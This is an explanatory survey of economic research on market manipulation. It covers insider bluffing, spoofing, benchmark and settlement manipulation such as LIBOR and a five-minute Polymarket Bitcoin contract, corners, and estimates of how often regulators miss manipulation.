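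An insider with good news buys shares and later sells them to the information seekers. An insider with bad news is not allowed to bet on a fall, but can imitate one with good news by buying shares and selling them to the information seekers before the truth comes out.

To see how the number of information seekers matters, suppose the share is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14. Ordinary holders start selling at 12 and want one cent more for each additional share. Insiders with good news always buy. Insiders with bad news do so one time in three, so one purchase in four is a bluff. After seeing a purchase, information seekers value the share at

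¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10 = 13

The bluffers in this model know that the share is worth 10, so this is lower than the 13.50 in the earlier example.

A single information seeker would buy only a few shares in order to keep the price down. The more of them there are, the less each can hold the price down, and competition pushes it towards 13. With N information seekers, the price rises from 12 to 12 + N/(N + 1). The manipulator earns most by buying until the price has risen half as much as it will have risen by the time of the sale.

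| Information seekers | Manipulator buys at | Manipulator sells at | Shares | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.25 | 12.50 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 12.40 | 12.80 | 40 | 16.00 |
| 9 | 12.45 | 12.90 | 45 | 20.25 |
| Very many | 12.50 | 13.00 | 50 | 25.00 |

Competition among information seekers also makes the manipulator's bluff harder to detect. An insider with good news could wait and hold shares worth 14. If such insiders always waited, an early sale would reveal a bluff. The model assumes that waiting has a cost, for example because too much of the insider's wealth is tied up in one company. With one information seeker, the honest insider sells early only if waiting costs at least 1.50 a share. With nine, the price is higher, so a cost of 1.10 is enough.

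Information seekers nevertheless make money on average, since they value the shares at 13 and pay slightly less. The ordinary holders bear the loss because they sell along a fixed schedule and never ask why somebody is buying. That behaviour is probably the least realistic part of the model. The manipulator can profit from the information seekers partly because they only interpret other people's trades. Traders who could find out whether there was any real news about the company would threaten that profit.

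Aggarwal and Wu found some support in their SEC cases, where manipulators sold at higher prices when the shares traded more actively.

Manipulation stops being profitable if it becomes too common. In the worked example of a bluff, if every insider with bad news bought shares, information seekers would learn nothing from a purchase and would pay no more than 12, so the profit would disappear. But each attempt earns more as manipulation becomes rarer. If enforcement reduced bluffs from one purchase in four to one in ten, the profit from a successful bluff with nine information seekers would rise from 20.25 to 51.84, before any penalty. Aggarwal and Wu still favour enforcement because it makes prices more accurate. Judging by their model, though, losses alone would not eliminate manipulation, because bluffing is most profitable when it is rare.

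### Spoofing as a cheaper bluff

All these manipulators have to trade shares to send a false signal, but a spoofer tries to send one using only orders. A spoofer who wants to buy at a low price can place large orders to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy, and cancel the sell orders. The US Justice Department charged the trader Navinder Sarao with manipulation in 2015. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) recounts the allegation that he placed orders worth about $200 million that seemed to bet on a fall, then replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

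*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) explains why people respond to orders that others can easily cancel. Traders also cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a sudden change in their need for cash, and an order that was sincere when placed still contains information about the share's value. A market maker who cannot tell such an order from a fake one should therefore give both some weight.

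Suppose a market maker values a share at 12 before seeing a cancelled sell order. If the order was sincere, the share is worth 11.50 on average. If it was fake, the sender really wants to buy and may have good news, so the share is worth 12.50. When one in five such orders is fake, the market maker lowers the estimate to

⅘ × 11.50 + ⅕ × 12.50 = 11.70

The spoofer can then buy for about 30 cents less. When half the orders are fake, the estimate stays at 12, so spoofing has no effect.

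In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, traders take up spoofing until the gain is no larger than the penalty they expect. Without honest cancellations, market makers would ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would be unprofitable. High-frequency traders therefore help spoofers go unnoticed by cancelling orders so often, even if they never spoof.

Spoofing is most common in the model when the share of informed traders is intermediate. If few traders are informed, orders barely move the price, including fake ones. If many are informed, a trader who offers to sell and then buys looks suspicious, because an honest informed trader would not change direction. A spoofer can also place the fake order in one asset and trade another whose value is related. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that warning traders about spoofing is not enough to neutralise it, so penalties can help.

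Their market maker knows how common spoofing is and responds perfectly. Wang and colleagues simulated a market with less sophisticated traders, who chose between two kinds of strategy. One kind adds a random margin to the trader's own estimate of the share's value. It ignores the order book, so a spoofer can't mislead a trader who uses it. The other kind uses recent orders to estimate how likely others are to accept each possible price, and chooses the price with the highest expected gain.

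In a range of simulated markets without a spoofer, traders did better by learning from the order book. This learning also made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains. But it let a spoofer push prices up by keeping large buy orders just below the highest price anyone was offering to pay. Orders placed there suggested strong demand but were unlikely to trade.

Wang and colleagues then let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer of them learned from the order book, but some still did. Most orders in the book were still genuine, and traders who ignored the book gave up useful information to avoid a few false orders. The traders' total gains were lower than without the spoofer, and the market could still be spoofed.

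An exchange can make spoofing harder by hiding the part of the order book closest to the current price. In the simulations, a spoofer who probed for the hidden prices spent more effort and took more risk than the information was worth. But honest traders lose information too, so hiding part of the book helped only in some markets. Wang and colleagues also tested traders who kept learning from the order book but ignored orders at the prices where spoofing was most likely.

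## Profits from outside positions and control of supply

The bluffers and spoofers described so far have to profit from the asset they trade. A trader can also accept a loss on that asset if the trades raise the value of an outside position. An outside position is a holding or contract whose value depends on the asset's price but which the trader does not use to move that price. According to Verstein, the legal scholar Steve Thel thought manipulators were much more likely to deter themselves if they had to resell at a profit than if they held such contracts.

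### When the loss is worth taking

*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) gives an example from the housing market. An index reports the average price of recent condominium sales in an area, where 19 have sold for $500,000 each. An owner then sells another for $100,000, which lowers the index to $480,000. If other sellers set their prices by the index, the owner can buy 50 condominiums for $480,000 each. The owner loses $400,000 on the sale but saves $1 million on the purchases, for a net gain of $600,000. This takes no market power, since anyone can find a buyer at a fifth of the usual price.

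The same reasoning gives a condition for shares. Suppose each share bought raises the price by k dollars. Buying Q shares raises it by kQ, and the buyer pays on average kQ/2 more per share than the starting price. Suppose also that the price falls all the way back before the buyer can resell. The trade then loses kQ²/2. If the buyer has an outside position that gains as much as D shares would, and it pays out while the price is still high, the position gains DkQ. The profit is

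DkQ − kQ²/2 = kQ × (D − Q/2)

This is positive whenever Q is below 2D and greatest when Q equals D. The table uses k = $0.00001 and D = 100,000 shares.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Gain on outside position | Loss on trading | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | $0.50 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 150,000 | $1.50 | $150,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
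| 200,000 | $2.00 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The assumption about resale is unfavorable to the trader. If the price stayed up until the resale and then fell only as the trader sold, the trader would break even on the shares and keep the whole gain on the outside position.

Whether Q is below 2D does not depend on k, so a more liquid market makes the profit smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss unless trading has other costs. If buying and reselling also costs five cents a share, the first share bought is worthwhile only if kD is more than five cents, so the outside position has to exceed 5,000 shares. In a market ten times as liquid, it would have to exceed 50,000. Fischel and Ross's point about liquid markets therefore still holds for people with small outside positions.

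Many outside positions are large. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, compares trade in natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel with trade in futures tied to its price. The trades behind the price benchmark cover about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the futures for a single delivery month often cover more than 75 million. People prefer the futures because they can trade them without storing or transporting gas.

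Zhang also suggests a test for manipulation, which is to ask whether the trades would have made sense for someone who held no contracts.

### Closing prices and benchmarks

A manipulator whose contract pays according to a closing price does not have to find a buyer. In the 1980s the investor Ivan Boesky agreed to sell his block of Gulf & Western shares back to the company at the next day's closing price, so his own sale could not push the price down. By Yadlin's account, he then asked another trader, Mulheren, to bid up the price, and gained $850,000 as a result. A court later acquitted Mulheren.

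Benchmarks, which summarise market prices in one published number, are easier to move than the market as a whole because they usually draw on a small part of it. Verstein describes a currency benchmark calculated from trades on a single venue over two minutes. A manipulator can bias it without building up a large holding by buying aggressively on that venue and selling elsewhere.

Onur and Reiffen (2018), in *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, studied a benchmark of this kind for corn futures in Chicago. Holders of futures receive or pay the day's change in the settlement price in cash every evening. Until June 2012, the exchange calculated this price only from trades made on its trading floor in the last minute of the day. About 12 percent of the day's floor trading took place in that minute, compared with 4.5 percent of electronic trading. After the exchange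 began to count electronic trades as well, floor trading in the last minute fell sharply, and price movements at the close became less likely to reverse by the next morning.

Part of the fall could be innocent, because traders who wanted to deal at the settlement price no longer needed to use the floor. The records of individual traders are stronger evidence of manipulation. Under the old rule, floor traders who already held more futures were more likely to be buying in the last minute, whereas traders winding down large holdings would have been selling.

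Banks could manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark for interest rates, without trading. The benchmark came from a daily survey in which a small number of banks reported the rate at which they could borrow. Some of these banks held contracts whose value depended on the result. A bank loses no money by giving a false answer, so the loss term in the formula is zero, and lying is profitable for any bank with an outside position, however small, unless somebody punishes it. In 2014, contracts with a notional value of more than $160 trillion referred to dollar LIBOR. According to Zhang, banks have paid over $8 billion in fines for manipulating LIBOR and other interest rate benchmarks.

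### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

Most prediction-market contracts pay out on events that traders cannot control, such as elections, but some newer ones pay out on the price of an asset, which traders can move.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A tiny change in price can therefore determine whether the contract pays theLIteral dollar or nothing. The contract launched in February 2026 and at first settled on the price at a single moment.

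After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on the largest Bitcoin exchange grew by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was much larger when bettors thought the two outcomes were about equally likely. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that news did not cause all of the movement.

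Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of windows with the most unusual burst of trading at the end. When the burst went against a side that bettors had given at least a 90 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for favourites in ordinary windows. This comparison proves little by itself, since real news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst of trading and make the favourite more likely to lose.

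A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the last 60 seconds. News presumably kept arriving as before, but the extra trading at the end of close windows disappeared. After the change, late bursts against a strong favourite succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, hardly more than in ordinary windows.

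During two months before the rule change, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues selected the 821 accounts partly because they had made money in those windows, so some may have been lucky. The same problem affects their comparison of profits before and after the change. Accounts that had earned $3,168 per suspicious window as a group earned only $6 afterwards, but accounts chosen for past profits would tend to do worse later under any rule.

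### Corners and squeezes

Some contracts require the seller to deliver the asset, so they don't need a settlement price. In the model of *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* (2009), simple contracts with physical delivery give their holders no reason to move the share price. Zhang's analysis, by contrast, applies in the same way to physical delivery and cash settlement. Delivery also allows another kind of manipulation, in which the manipulator profits because others have to buy the asset from it.

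Pirrong (1994), in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*, explains how this works in futures markets. Someone who has sold wheat futures must deliver wheat at a stated place and time, unless they buy back the contracts first. At least 95 percent of contracts end without delivery, but a buyer who refuses to sell can insist on delivery.

A corner or squeeze requires that the cost of bringing in another unit rise as deliveries increase, for example because nearby stocks run out and sellers have to outbid users in distant places. One trader must also hold enough contracts to demand so many deliveries that the last units are expensive to bring in.

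Suppose a trader has bought futures for 100 units at the competitive price of $8 and demands delivery of 60. After sellers have found those 60, one more would cost them $10, so they will pay up to $10 a unit to cancel the other 40 contracts. The trader gains $80 on these. But the 60 delivered units are in a place that now has too much of the commodity. If the trader sells them for $7 each, the loss is $60, which leaves a profit of $20. At $6.50 each, the loss is $90 and the corner fails.

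The fall in price after a corner, known as "burying the corpse", can be very expensive. Ledgerwood and Carpenter describe how the Sumitomo trader Yasuo Hamanaka cornered the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses in 1995 and 1996 while controlling less than five percent of the world's physical supply. When regulators took an interest and the buying stopped, copper prices fell and Sumitomo lost billions of dollars.

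A corner can work even when the sellers know that the price is artificial, whereas a bluff fails once others recognize it. Sellers who have promised to deliver must still find the commodity or pay. They can protect themselves only beforehand, by closing their contracts early or demanding a higher price for them. Pirrong notes that fear of a corner alone can raise futures prices, which fall again when the fear proves groundless.

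Pirrong agreed with Fischel and Ross about plain round trips, because he saw no credible evidence that selling futures moves their price more than buying them back. But he considered corners a real danger.

Replacing delivery with a cash payment does not always make manipulation harder. Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, showed that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a contract with delivery that is harder for a large buyer to corner. But that contract is easier for large sellers to manipulate.

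### Why foresight is only a partial defence

Anyone who sells a contract tied to a price can anticipate that the buyer may try to move that price. Sellers could respond by charging more or refusing to deal, which might end the manipulation.

In the model of Dai and colleagues, everyone who sets prices foresees the manipulation. Dealers in Bitcoin know how often a late purchase comes from someone who holds the contract, so they raise the price less after such a purchase. This makes pushing the price cheaper but less effective. In the numerical example, the formulas imply that the manipulator makes about 4 percent of contract purchases. She pays 50 cents for each contract and makes about 5 cents on it after the cost of pushing. Ordinary buyers also pay 50 cents, but their chance of winning falls from 50 to 47 percent because dealers respond less to honest late purchases too.

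This manipulator profits because she limits how often she manipulates. If she took the dealers' prices as given, she would manipulate more and more often until she made no profit. Competition among many manipulators would presumably also drive profits to zero, as happened when bluffing spread in the earlier example.

The ordinary buyers in this model can't respond, because they trade for reasons outside it, but real bettors could stop trading. People who use contracts to protect themselves against price changes have more reason to stay, and in Zhang's model they do. Each large trader in that model pushes the price in favour of their own contracts, which makes the settlement price less predictable for everyone. This can leave even the manipulators worse off as a group, although each does better by manipulating than by abstaining. Some also buy more contracts than they need for protection because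 they expect to profit from moving the price, so foresight can enlarge the outside positions that make manipulation profitable.

The other party to a contract loses whatever the first gains from a higher price, so it could also trade to push the price back down. *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* analyses a case in which both sides trade and their orders cancel out. But this defence requires a counterparty with a large enough position. Suppose one trader's contracts are equivalent to 100,000 shares, and 100 small investors hold the other side, with the equivalent of 1,000 shares each. At the five-cent trading cost used above, nobody with fewer than 5,000 gains from trading to move the price, so none of the small investors has a reason to resist alone.

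Regulators can limit how many contracts one trader may hold. In the formula, the greatest possible profit is kD²/2, so halving the outside position D cuts that profit to a quarter. Zhang finds that such limits can make everyone in the market better off. Limits also make corners harder, because a trader with fewer contracts can't demand as many deliveries.

Pirrong thinks position limits do too much harm, because they also stop speculators from taking on risks that producers and others want to pass on. He would rather deter manipulation with large fines after the event. Limits are also hard to apply to positions that regulators can't see, such as the privately agreed, off-exchange contracts that Ledgerwood and Carpenter mention.

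### Benchmarks that are harder to move

A benchmark's designer can make the benchmark more expensive to manipulate. Hernando-Veciana (2025) found in *From Means to Medians* that which way of combining prices best resists manipulation depends on what the manipulator has to pay for.

Suppose a benchmark combines nine prices, all equal to 100, and a manipulator wants to raise it by 1. If the benchmark is the mean, the manipulator can raise all nine prices by 1 or a single price by 9. If it is the median (the middle price), the manipulator has to raise five prices by 1. The table shows the cheapest method under two kinds of cost.

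| Benchmark | If moving a price costs the square of the distance | If moving a price costs 1, whatever the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Move nine prices by 1: cost 9 | Move one price by 9: cost 1 |
| Median | Move five prices by 1: cost 5 | Move five prices by 1: cost 5 |

The mean is harder to manipulate when large distortions are disproportionately expensive, and the median is harder when each price has a fixed cost. When both costs matter, Hernando-Veciana finds that the best choice is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest. (The proof for this mixed case assumes that all prices start out equal.)

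These results may explain why traditional benchmarks tend to be means, while those in decentralised finance, which runs on automated blockchain contracts, tend to be medians. Traders on a blockchain can sometimes borrow huge sums for an instant, which makes large distortions cheap, but they have to pay for at least one transaction for every price they move. In one case of manipulation, on the lending platform Mango Markets, a trader spent $10 million to inflate the reported price of a token, used the token as security to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million, and never repaid the loan.

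Other models of benchmark design assume different costs. In Duffie and Dworczak's, according to Hernando-Veciana, the manipulator chooses how much to trade at a distorted price, at a cost proportional to the volume. The weight a benchmark gives to large trades then matters. Jarrow and Li (2022) found that weighting prices by volume encourages manipulation by a large trader, while equal weighting discourages it. But *Principal Trading Arrangements*, by Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, identifies conditions under which a volume-weighted average is the best basis for a contract between a client and a dealer, while a closing price generally cannot be. No formula is best in every market, but a price taken at a single moment is a poor choice.

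The formula for outside positions shows how much averaging reduces the profit from manipulation. Under Polymarket's new rule, a push in the last ten seconds moves the 60-second average a sixth as much as it moves the price. For a push of a given size, the outside position therefore gains a sixth of DkQ, while the trading loss stays the same. The most profitable push is a sixth as large as before, and the profit from it is a thirty-sixth as large. The $50,000 profit in the earlier table would fall to about $1,400. With a trading cost of five cents a share, nobody with an outside position below 30,000 shares would gain by pushing the price.

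A manipulator could instead try to hold the price up for the whole minute, but would have to keep buying if each push soon faded. Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone switched to this strategy. They also found much weaker signs of manipulation in a fifteen-minute version of the contract, even when it still settled on a single price. Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price over a longer window, so a small push is less likely to decide the outcome.

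Hernando-Veciana treats benchmarks as one case of a wider problem in economics, in which people who generate data for a decision distort them in anticipation of how others will use them. The outside position can also be shares that a fund already owns. Onur and Reiffen cite evidence that mutual funds buy more of the shares they hold during the last hour of a quarter, which raises the return they report to investors. A fund may overpay for the new shares, but the higher closing price applies to its whole holding.

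## How common market manipulation is

If manipulation deters itself, it should be rare wherever traders have had time to learn that it loses money. How rare it is is hard to measure because manipulators hide what they do. Researchers mostly rely on the cases that regulators detect and prosecute, which are not a random sample. A regulator is more likely to notice a scheme that doubles a share price than one that moves it by half a percent, and more likely to win a case if the manipulator discussed the plan in emails.

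Counting cases therefore cannot show how common manipulation is. Suppose 4 in every 100,000 closing prices lead to a prosecution for manipulation. That rate would result if manipulators distorted 1 percent of closing prices and regulators prosecuted 0.4 percent of those distortions, but also if manipulators distorted only 0.01 percent and regulators prosecuted 40 percent.

### Estimating what regulators miss

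Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation: Prevalence and Determinants*, addressed this problem for closing prices. They used detection-controlled estimation, a method from the economist Jonathan Feinstein that jointly estimates how likely a violation is and how likely the authorities are to catch it.

They illustrate this with an imaginary population of 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low IQ. Each half contains ten manipulators. Regulators catch nine of the ten with a low IQ but only one of the ten with a high IQ. Anyone who counted convictions would conclude that 10 percent of people manipulate and that people with a low IQ are nine times as likely to do it. In fact, 20 percent of people manipulate, and the rate is the same in both groups.

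Now suppose that manipulators are unusually willing to take risks, and that each half contains ten such people. In the low-IQ half, regulators caught nine of the ten risk-takers. If risk-takers in the other half manipulate at the same rate, nine of them are manipulators too, even though regulators caught only one. The corrected estimate is 18 percent.

The correction works well here because regulators catch nearly every manipulator in one group. If they had caught only five of the ten with a low IQ, the same steps would have given an estimate of 10 percent, half the true figure. The full method also estimates the detection rate, so it can allow for regulators missing most manipulation everywhere. This requires assuming a particular mathematical curve that links a stock's features to the probabilities. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tried four other curves and found that the effects of most features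 hardly changed, but that check did not cover the overall amount of manipulation.

Their main model has three probabilities. M is the chance that someone manipulates a given closing price. D is the chance that automated surveillance then leads to a prosecution. I is the chance that a manipulation missed by surveillance comes to light some other way, for example through a complaint or an investigation of the same trader. The chance that a closing price leads to a prosecution is

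M × [D + (1 − D) × I]

The chance that someone manipulated a price that led to no prosecution is

M(1 − D)(1 − I) / [M(1 − D)(1 − I) + 1 − M]

If M is 2 percent and D and I are both 5 percent, this probability is 1.8 percent, so the lack of a prosecution is only weak evidence that a price was honest. Averaging the probability over all prices that led to no prosecution gives an estimate of how much manipulation regulators missed.

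The method needs at least one factor that affects manipulation but not detection, or the reverse. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used price movements that occur after the decision to manipulate. A jump in price at the close and a fall the next morning can alert a regulator, but a manipulator cannot observe either when making that decision. They also assumed that regulators never prosecute honest traders, and that manipulators who escape have something in common with those who are caught.

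Their data came from US and Canadian legal records. They found 184 usable instances between 1998 and 2005, counting each stock on each day as one instance, and compared them with about 1.25 million other closing prices. The instances came from only eight legal cases and involved 31 stocks on four exchanges.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that manipulators distort about 1.1 percent of closing prices, which would be about 33 a day in a market with 3,000 stocks. They also estimated that regulators leave 308 to 326 instances unprosecuted for every one they prosecute. That ratio counts instances rather than manipulators, and one manipulator can account for many instances. The eight prosecuted cases contained 23 instances each on average, so a regulator that misses one persistent manipulator misses many instances.

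Putniņš's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, gives almost the same figures: about 1.1 percent of closing prices manipulated, and roughly 300 unprosecuted instances for each prosecuted one. The thesis is not an independent check, since it uses the same approach and the same kind of cases.

To test the model, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out each legal case in turn and tried to predict it from the others. Given a closing price from a prosecuted case and an ordinary one, the model rated the first as more likely to have been manipulated about 90 percent of the time. That is impressive with so few cases, but it shows only that the model can detect the kind of manipulation that regulators prosecute. The 1 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate, and Comerton-Forde and Putniņš called for others to test it with different methods.

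A prosecution rate as low as one in 300 is plausible, because trades alone rarely prove intent and prosecutors often need a recorded phone call or an email. Regulators who lack such evidence sometimes just warn the trader. Manipulators also trade less aggressively to avoid attention. In some of the prosecuted instances the price did not rise, because the attempt failed or only slowed a fall.

### Which stocks and which days

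The prosecuted instances differed from other closing prices in several ways.

| | Prosecuted instances | Other closing prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the last trading day of a month | 31% | 5% |
| On the last trading day of a quarter | 20% | 2% |
| Median value of the company | $67 million | $236 million |
| Average number of analysts' forecasts | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Average share held by mutual funds | 5.5% | 12.0% |

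Some of these differences could arise because regulators notice some manipulation more easily than others. After correcting for detection, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš still found more manipulation at the ends of months and quarters and in stocks with few analysts. This fits Allen and Gale's explanation, since a bluff works best when outsiders cannot easily tell whether a buyer knows something they don't.

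When Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied the correction and sorted stocks into five groups from most to least liquid, they found that manipulation was most likely in the third and fourth groups. The prices of the most liquid stocks are hard to move, while few people have much to gain from moving the prices of the least liquid, because funds hold little of them and they rarely have options or other contracts tied to their price.

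Stocks with more mutual fund ownership were generally manipulated less, perhaps because funds monitor company insiders. But at the ends of months and quarters, fund ownership made manipulation more likely, which suggests that some manipulators were fund managers improving their reported returns.

Most of the eight legal cases involved somebody with an outside position, meaning that they gained from the closing price other than by reselling shares. Two involved fund managers who inflated their results and so collected higher fees. In another, a trader's firm paid him according to the market value of the shares he held. In a fourth, a large shareholder pushed up a price that was being used to set the terms of an acquisition.

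### American enforcement cases

Aggarwal and Wu's collection of SEC cases covers more kinds of manipulation, with 142 cases between January 1990 and October 2001. About 48 percent involved stocks traded over the counter, mostly shares of tiny companies with few disclosure duties. Another 17 percent involved the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or the main NASDAQ market. The market was unknown for 30 percent.

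Such counts partly reflect where and how hard regulators look. The SEC brought one of these cases in 1994 and 30 in the first ten months of 2001. Putniņš found that closing price manipulation is more common on larger exchanges, but that regulators detect a larger share of it on smaller ones. If the same holds for other kinds of manipulation, counting cases would understate manipulation more on large exchanges than on small ones.

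Company size may also matter less than disclosure. Aggarwal and Wu found only two cases of manipulation on NASDAQ's market for small companies, where the disclosure rules resembled those of its main market.

Few of the manipulators were outsiders who only bought and sold shares. Brokers took part in 64 percent of the cases, company insiders in 48 percent and large shareholders in 32 percent. Manipulators spread rumours in 56 percent of the cases and used wash trades or accounts in other people's names in 40 percent. In 55 percent they bought shares and then sold them, often alongside another method. About 85 percent of the cases involved raising a price, and less than 1 percent lowering one.

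Prices rose sharply in these schemes. Aggarwal and Wu did not know when the manipulators bought and sold, so they split each manipulation period in half and assumed that the buying came first. The average return was 221 percent from before the manipulation to the first half, and a further 174 percent from the first half to the second. A few extreme cases probably pull up these averages. In the year after the manipulation, prices fell by 27 percent on average but stayed above their original level.

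These are changes in price. Aggarwal and Wu had no systematic data on the manipulators' profits, though they describe some large gains. In 1999 and 2000, the managers of WAMEX Holdings and a stock promoter drove its shares from $1.375 to $22 with false announcements and prearranged trades. According to the SEC, the promoter and others sold 6.9 million shares for a profit of more than $24 million. The brokerage Duke & Company made over $10 million in 1996 by restricting the supply of newly issued shares in Paravant Computer Systems while lining up customers to buy them.

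Manipulation can require a lot of money. In one Chinese case, manipulators used about 5.4 billion renminbi to push the share price of China Venture Capital from about 10 renminbi in 1998 to 84 in 2000, at one point holding more than half of the company. The scheme collapsed in January 2001 and the price fell to 15. The main manipulator made between 110 and 169 million renminbi, or 2 to 3 percent of the money used.

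### Brokers in Karachi and Istanbul

Trading records avoid the bias of court cases because they include people who were never prosecuted. *Unchecked Intermediaries* (Khwaja and Mian, 2004) uses every broker's daily trades on Pakistan's main stock exchange, in Karachi, from December 1998 to August 2001, covering 147 brokers and 648 stocks.

The records did not show whether a broker was trading for customers or for himself, so Khwaja and Mian inferred it. A broker with many customers will usually both buy and sell a stock on the same day, in different amounts. If a broker only bought, only sold, or bought and sold exactly the same number of shares that day, Khwaja and Mian took it as a sign that he was trading for himself or for a single group. They then calculated how often each broker did this in each stock.

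Brokers who always traded this way had annual returns about 48 percentage points higher than those who never did. This estimate compares brokers within the same stock and gives more weight to those who invested more. If brokers bought partly with borrowed money, which the exchange allowed, the gap was between 72 and 89 points. Khwaja and Mian estimated that outside investors lost about $100 million a year to these brokers, and that this made up 44 percent of brokers' total earnings.

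The size of the gap is uncertain. A draft from the previous year, Khwaja and Mian (2003), *Price Manipulation and "Phantom" Markets*, put it at only 4 to 8 percent a year. The published version, *Unchecked intermediaries*, kept the higher range of 50 to 90 points. Such a large difference suggests that the result depends heavily on how one calculates returns.

Khwaja and Mian thought the brokers were running a pump-and-dump scheme. Brokers would trade a stock back and forth among themselves while it was cheap, attract investors who follow rising prices, sell to them and leave, after which the price would fall. In line with this, prices were about 5 percent below their average when brokers trading for themselves dominated both buying and selling, and about 6 percent above it when outside investors dominated both.

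Future returns followed the same pattern. Stocks that the brokers had been trading among themselves beat the market by 0.12 percent in the following week, and stocks that outsiders had been trading among themselves lagged it by 0.20 percent. The first figure is only about 6 percent a year, far less than the 48-point gap. But the brokers knew roughly when they would stop trading among themselves, and in weeks just before they stopped, the gain was 0.56 percent.

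Trading between several brokers predicted returns in this way, but a single broker's trades did not. Fischel and Ross might have expected this, since brokers who pass shares among themselves avoid most of the cost of ordinary buying and selling, much as in a wash sale.

In *Price Manipulation by Intermediaries*, Imisiker, Ozcan and Tas (2015) looked for the same scheme in trades on the Istanbul Stock Exchange between 2003 and 2006. Many of the brokers' trades fitted the pattern, but brokers who made more such trades earned only "marginally higher profits".

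*Stock Price Manipulation: Corporate Actions and the Exploitation of Retail Investors in China* (2020) presents account records suggesting that insiders in Shanghai used stock splits, which divide each share into several cheaper ones, to attract small investors and inflate prices. Some insiders then sold large blocks of shares. Insiders could also profit without selling, by borrowing against the overpriced shares. Other large accounts bought before the splits and sold afterwards.

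### The stock pools of the 1920s

The stock pools of the 1920s are the most famous American example of market manipulation, but they may not have been manipulative. In each pool, a group of investors had one manager trade a particular stock on their behalf. A Senate committee concluded that the pools had rigged prices, and its findings helped bring about the American laws against manipulation.

*Market Manipulation* (Jiang, Mahoney and Mei, 2004) compared daily prices and trading volumes for 55 of the 107 stocks that the Senate had named with those of other stocks in the same industry. Trading rose when a pool began, and the price rose by about 4 percent on average relative to the industry. If the pools had inflated prices and sold to the public, prices should have fallen back afterwards, but they did not while the pools were apparently selling.

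Jiang and colleagues then followed the stocks from September 1929 to the end of 1939, through the crash and the Depression. The pool stocks did worse than their industries, but only because of companies that were issuing new shares when the pool began. Those pools had mostly helped sell the new shares, and their stocks had not risen unusually. The other pool stocks performed almost exactly like their industries over the decade.

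Pool members' private information better explains most of the gains. At least 12 of the 55 pools included a director or officer of the company whose stock the pool traded. The pool in Radio Corporation of America started shortly before news of merger talks came out. Another bought Standard Oil of California just before oil companies raised petrol prices and ended a price war. People who sold to these pools missed out on the gains, but the pools had not distorted the price.

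The 55 stocks' returns during the pools ranged from −24 to +42 percent relative to their industries, so the average could mask individual cases of manipulation. Jiang and colleagues found one strong candidate, the car maker Studebaker, whose shares rose during heavy pool trading and did badly in the long run. But its shares kept pace with those of other car makers until 1933, when the company ran into the financial trouble that led to its bankruptcy.

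### Opportunities for spoofing in cryptocurrency

Some cryptocurrency manipulators are easy to identify because they recruit in public. *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes*, a 2019 conference paper, describes organisers who set up groups and advertise on social media for people to help push up a price. Spoofers don't advertise, so researchers have to identify them from their orders.

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) estimated how many orders on the exchange Coinbase could have served as spoofs. They trained a neural network to predict how a new order affects the price over the next second. For each buy order, they then calculated whether a trader with $100 worth of cryptocurrency to sell would expect to do better by also placing that buy order, after accounting for fees and the risk that the buy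 order would trade. They treated sell orders in the same way.

Between 4 and 7 December 2024, traders placed about 8.6 million orders of at least $4,500. About 31 percent of these would have given the imaginary spoofer an expected gain. Among orders of all sizes, the share was 7 percent.

This measures the opportunity for manipulation. Fabre and Challet did not know who placed the orders, and an honest trader's large order can move a price just as a fake one does. Some of the suspicious orders came in bursts of similar, round-number sizes at several prices, as spoofers' orders often do, but market makers also place orders at several prices for ordinary reasons.

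The opportunities were also small. In the second after a large suspicious order, the price moved in the order's direction by an average of 0.0015 percent, compared with 0.0005 percent after other large orders. The imaginary spoofer could have gained a few cents at most on a $100 sale, while risking an order that averaged about $25,000. A real spoofer would need to sell more than $100 at a time or repeat the trick very often. Fabre and Challet trained their network on orders from December 2022, so they had to assume that prices still responded to orders in much the same way two years later.

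### Whether common means profitable

Market manipulation can persist even if it loses money, as long as newcomers replace the traders who give up, so its persistence does not prove that it pays. If 1,000 traders took up manipulation every year and each lost money ten times before giving up, there would be 10,000 attempts a year even though every manipulator learned to stop.

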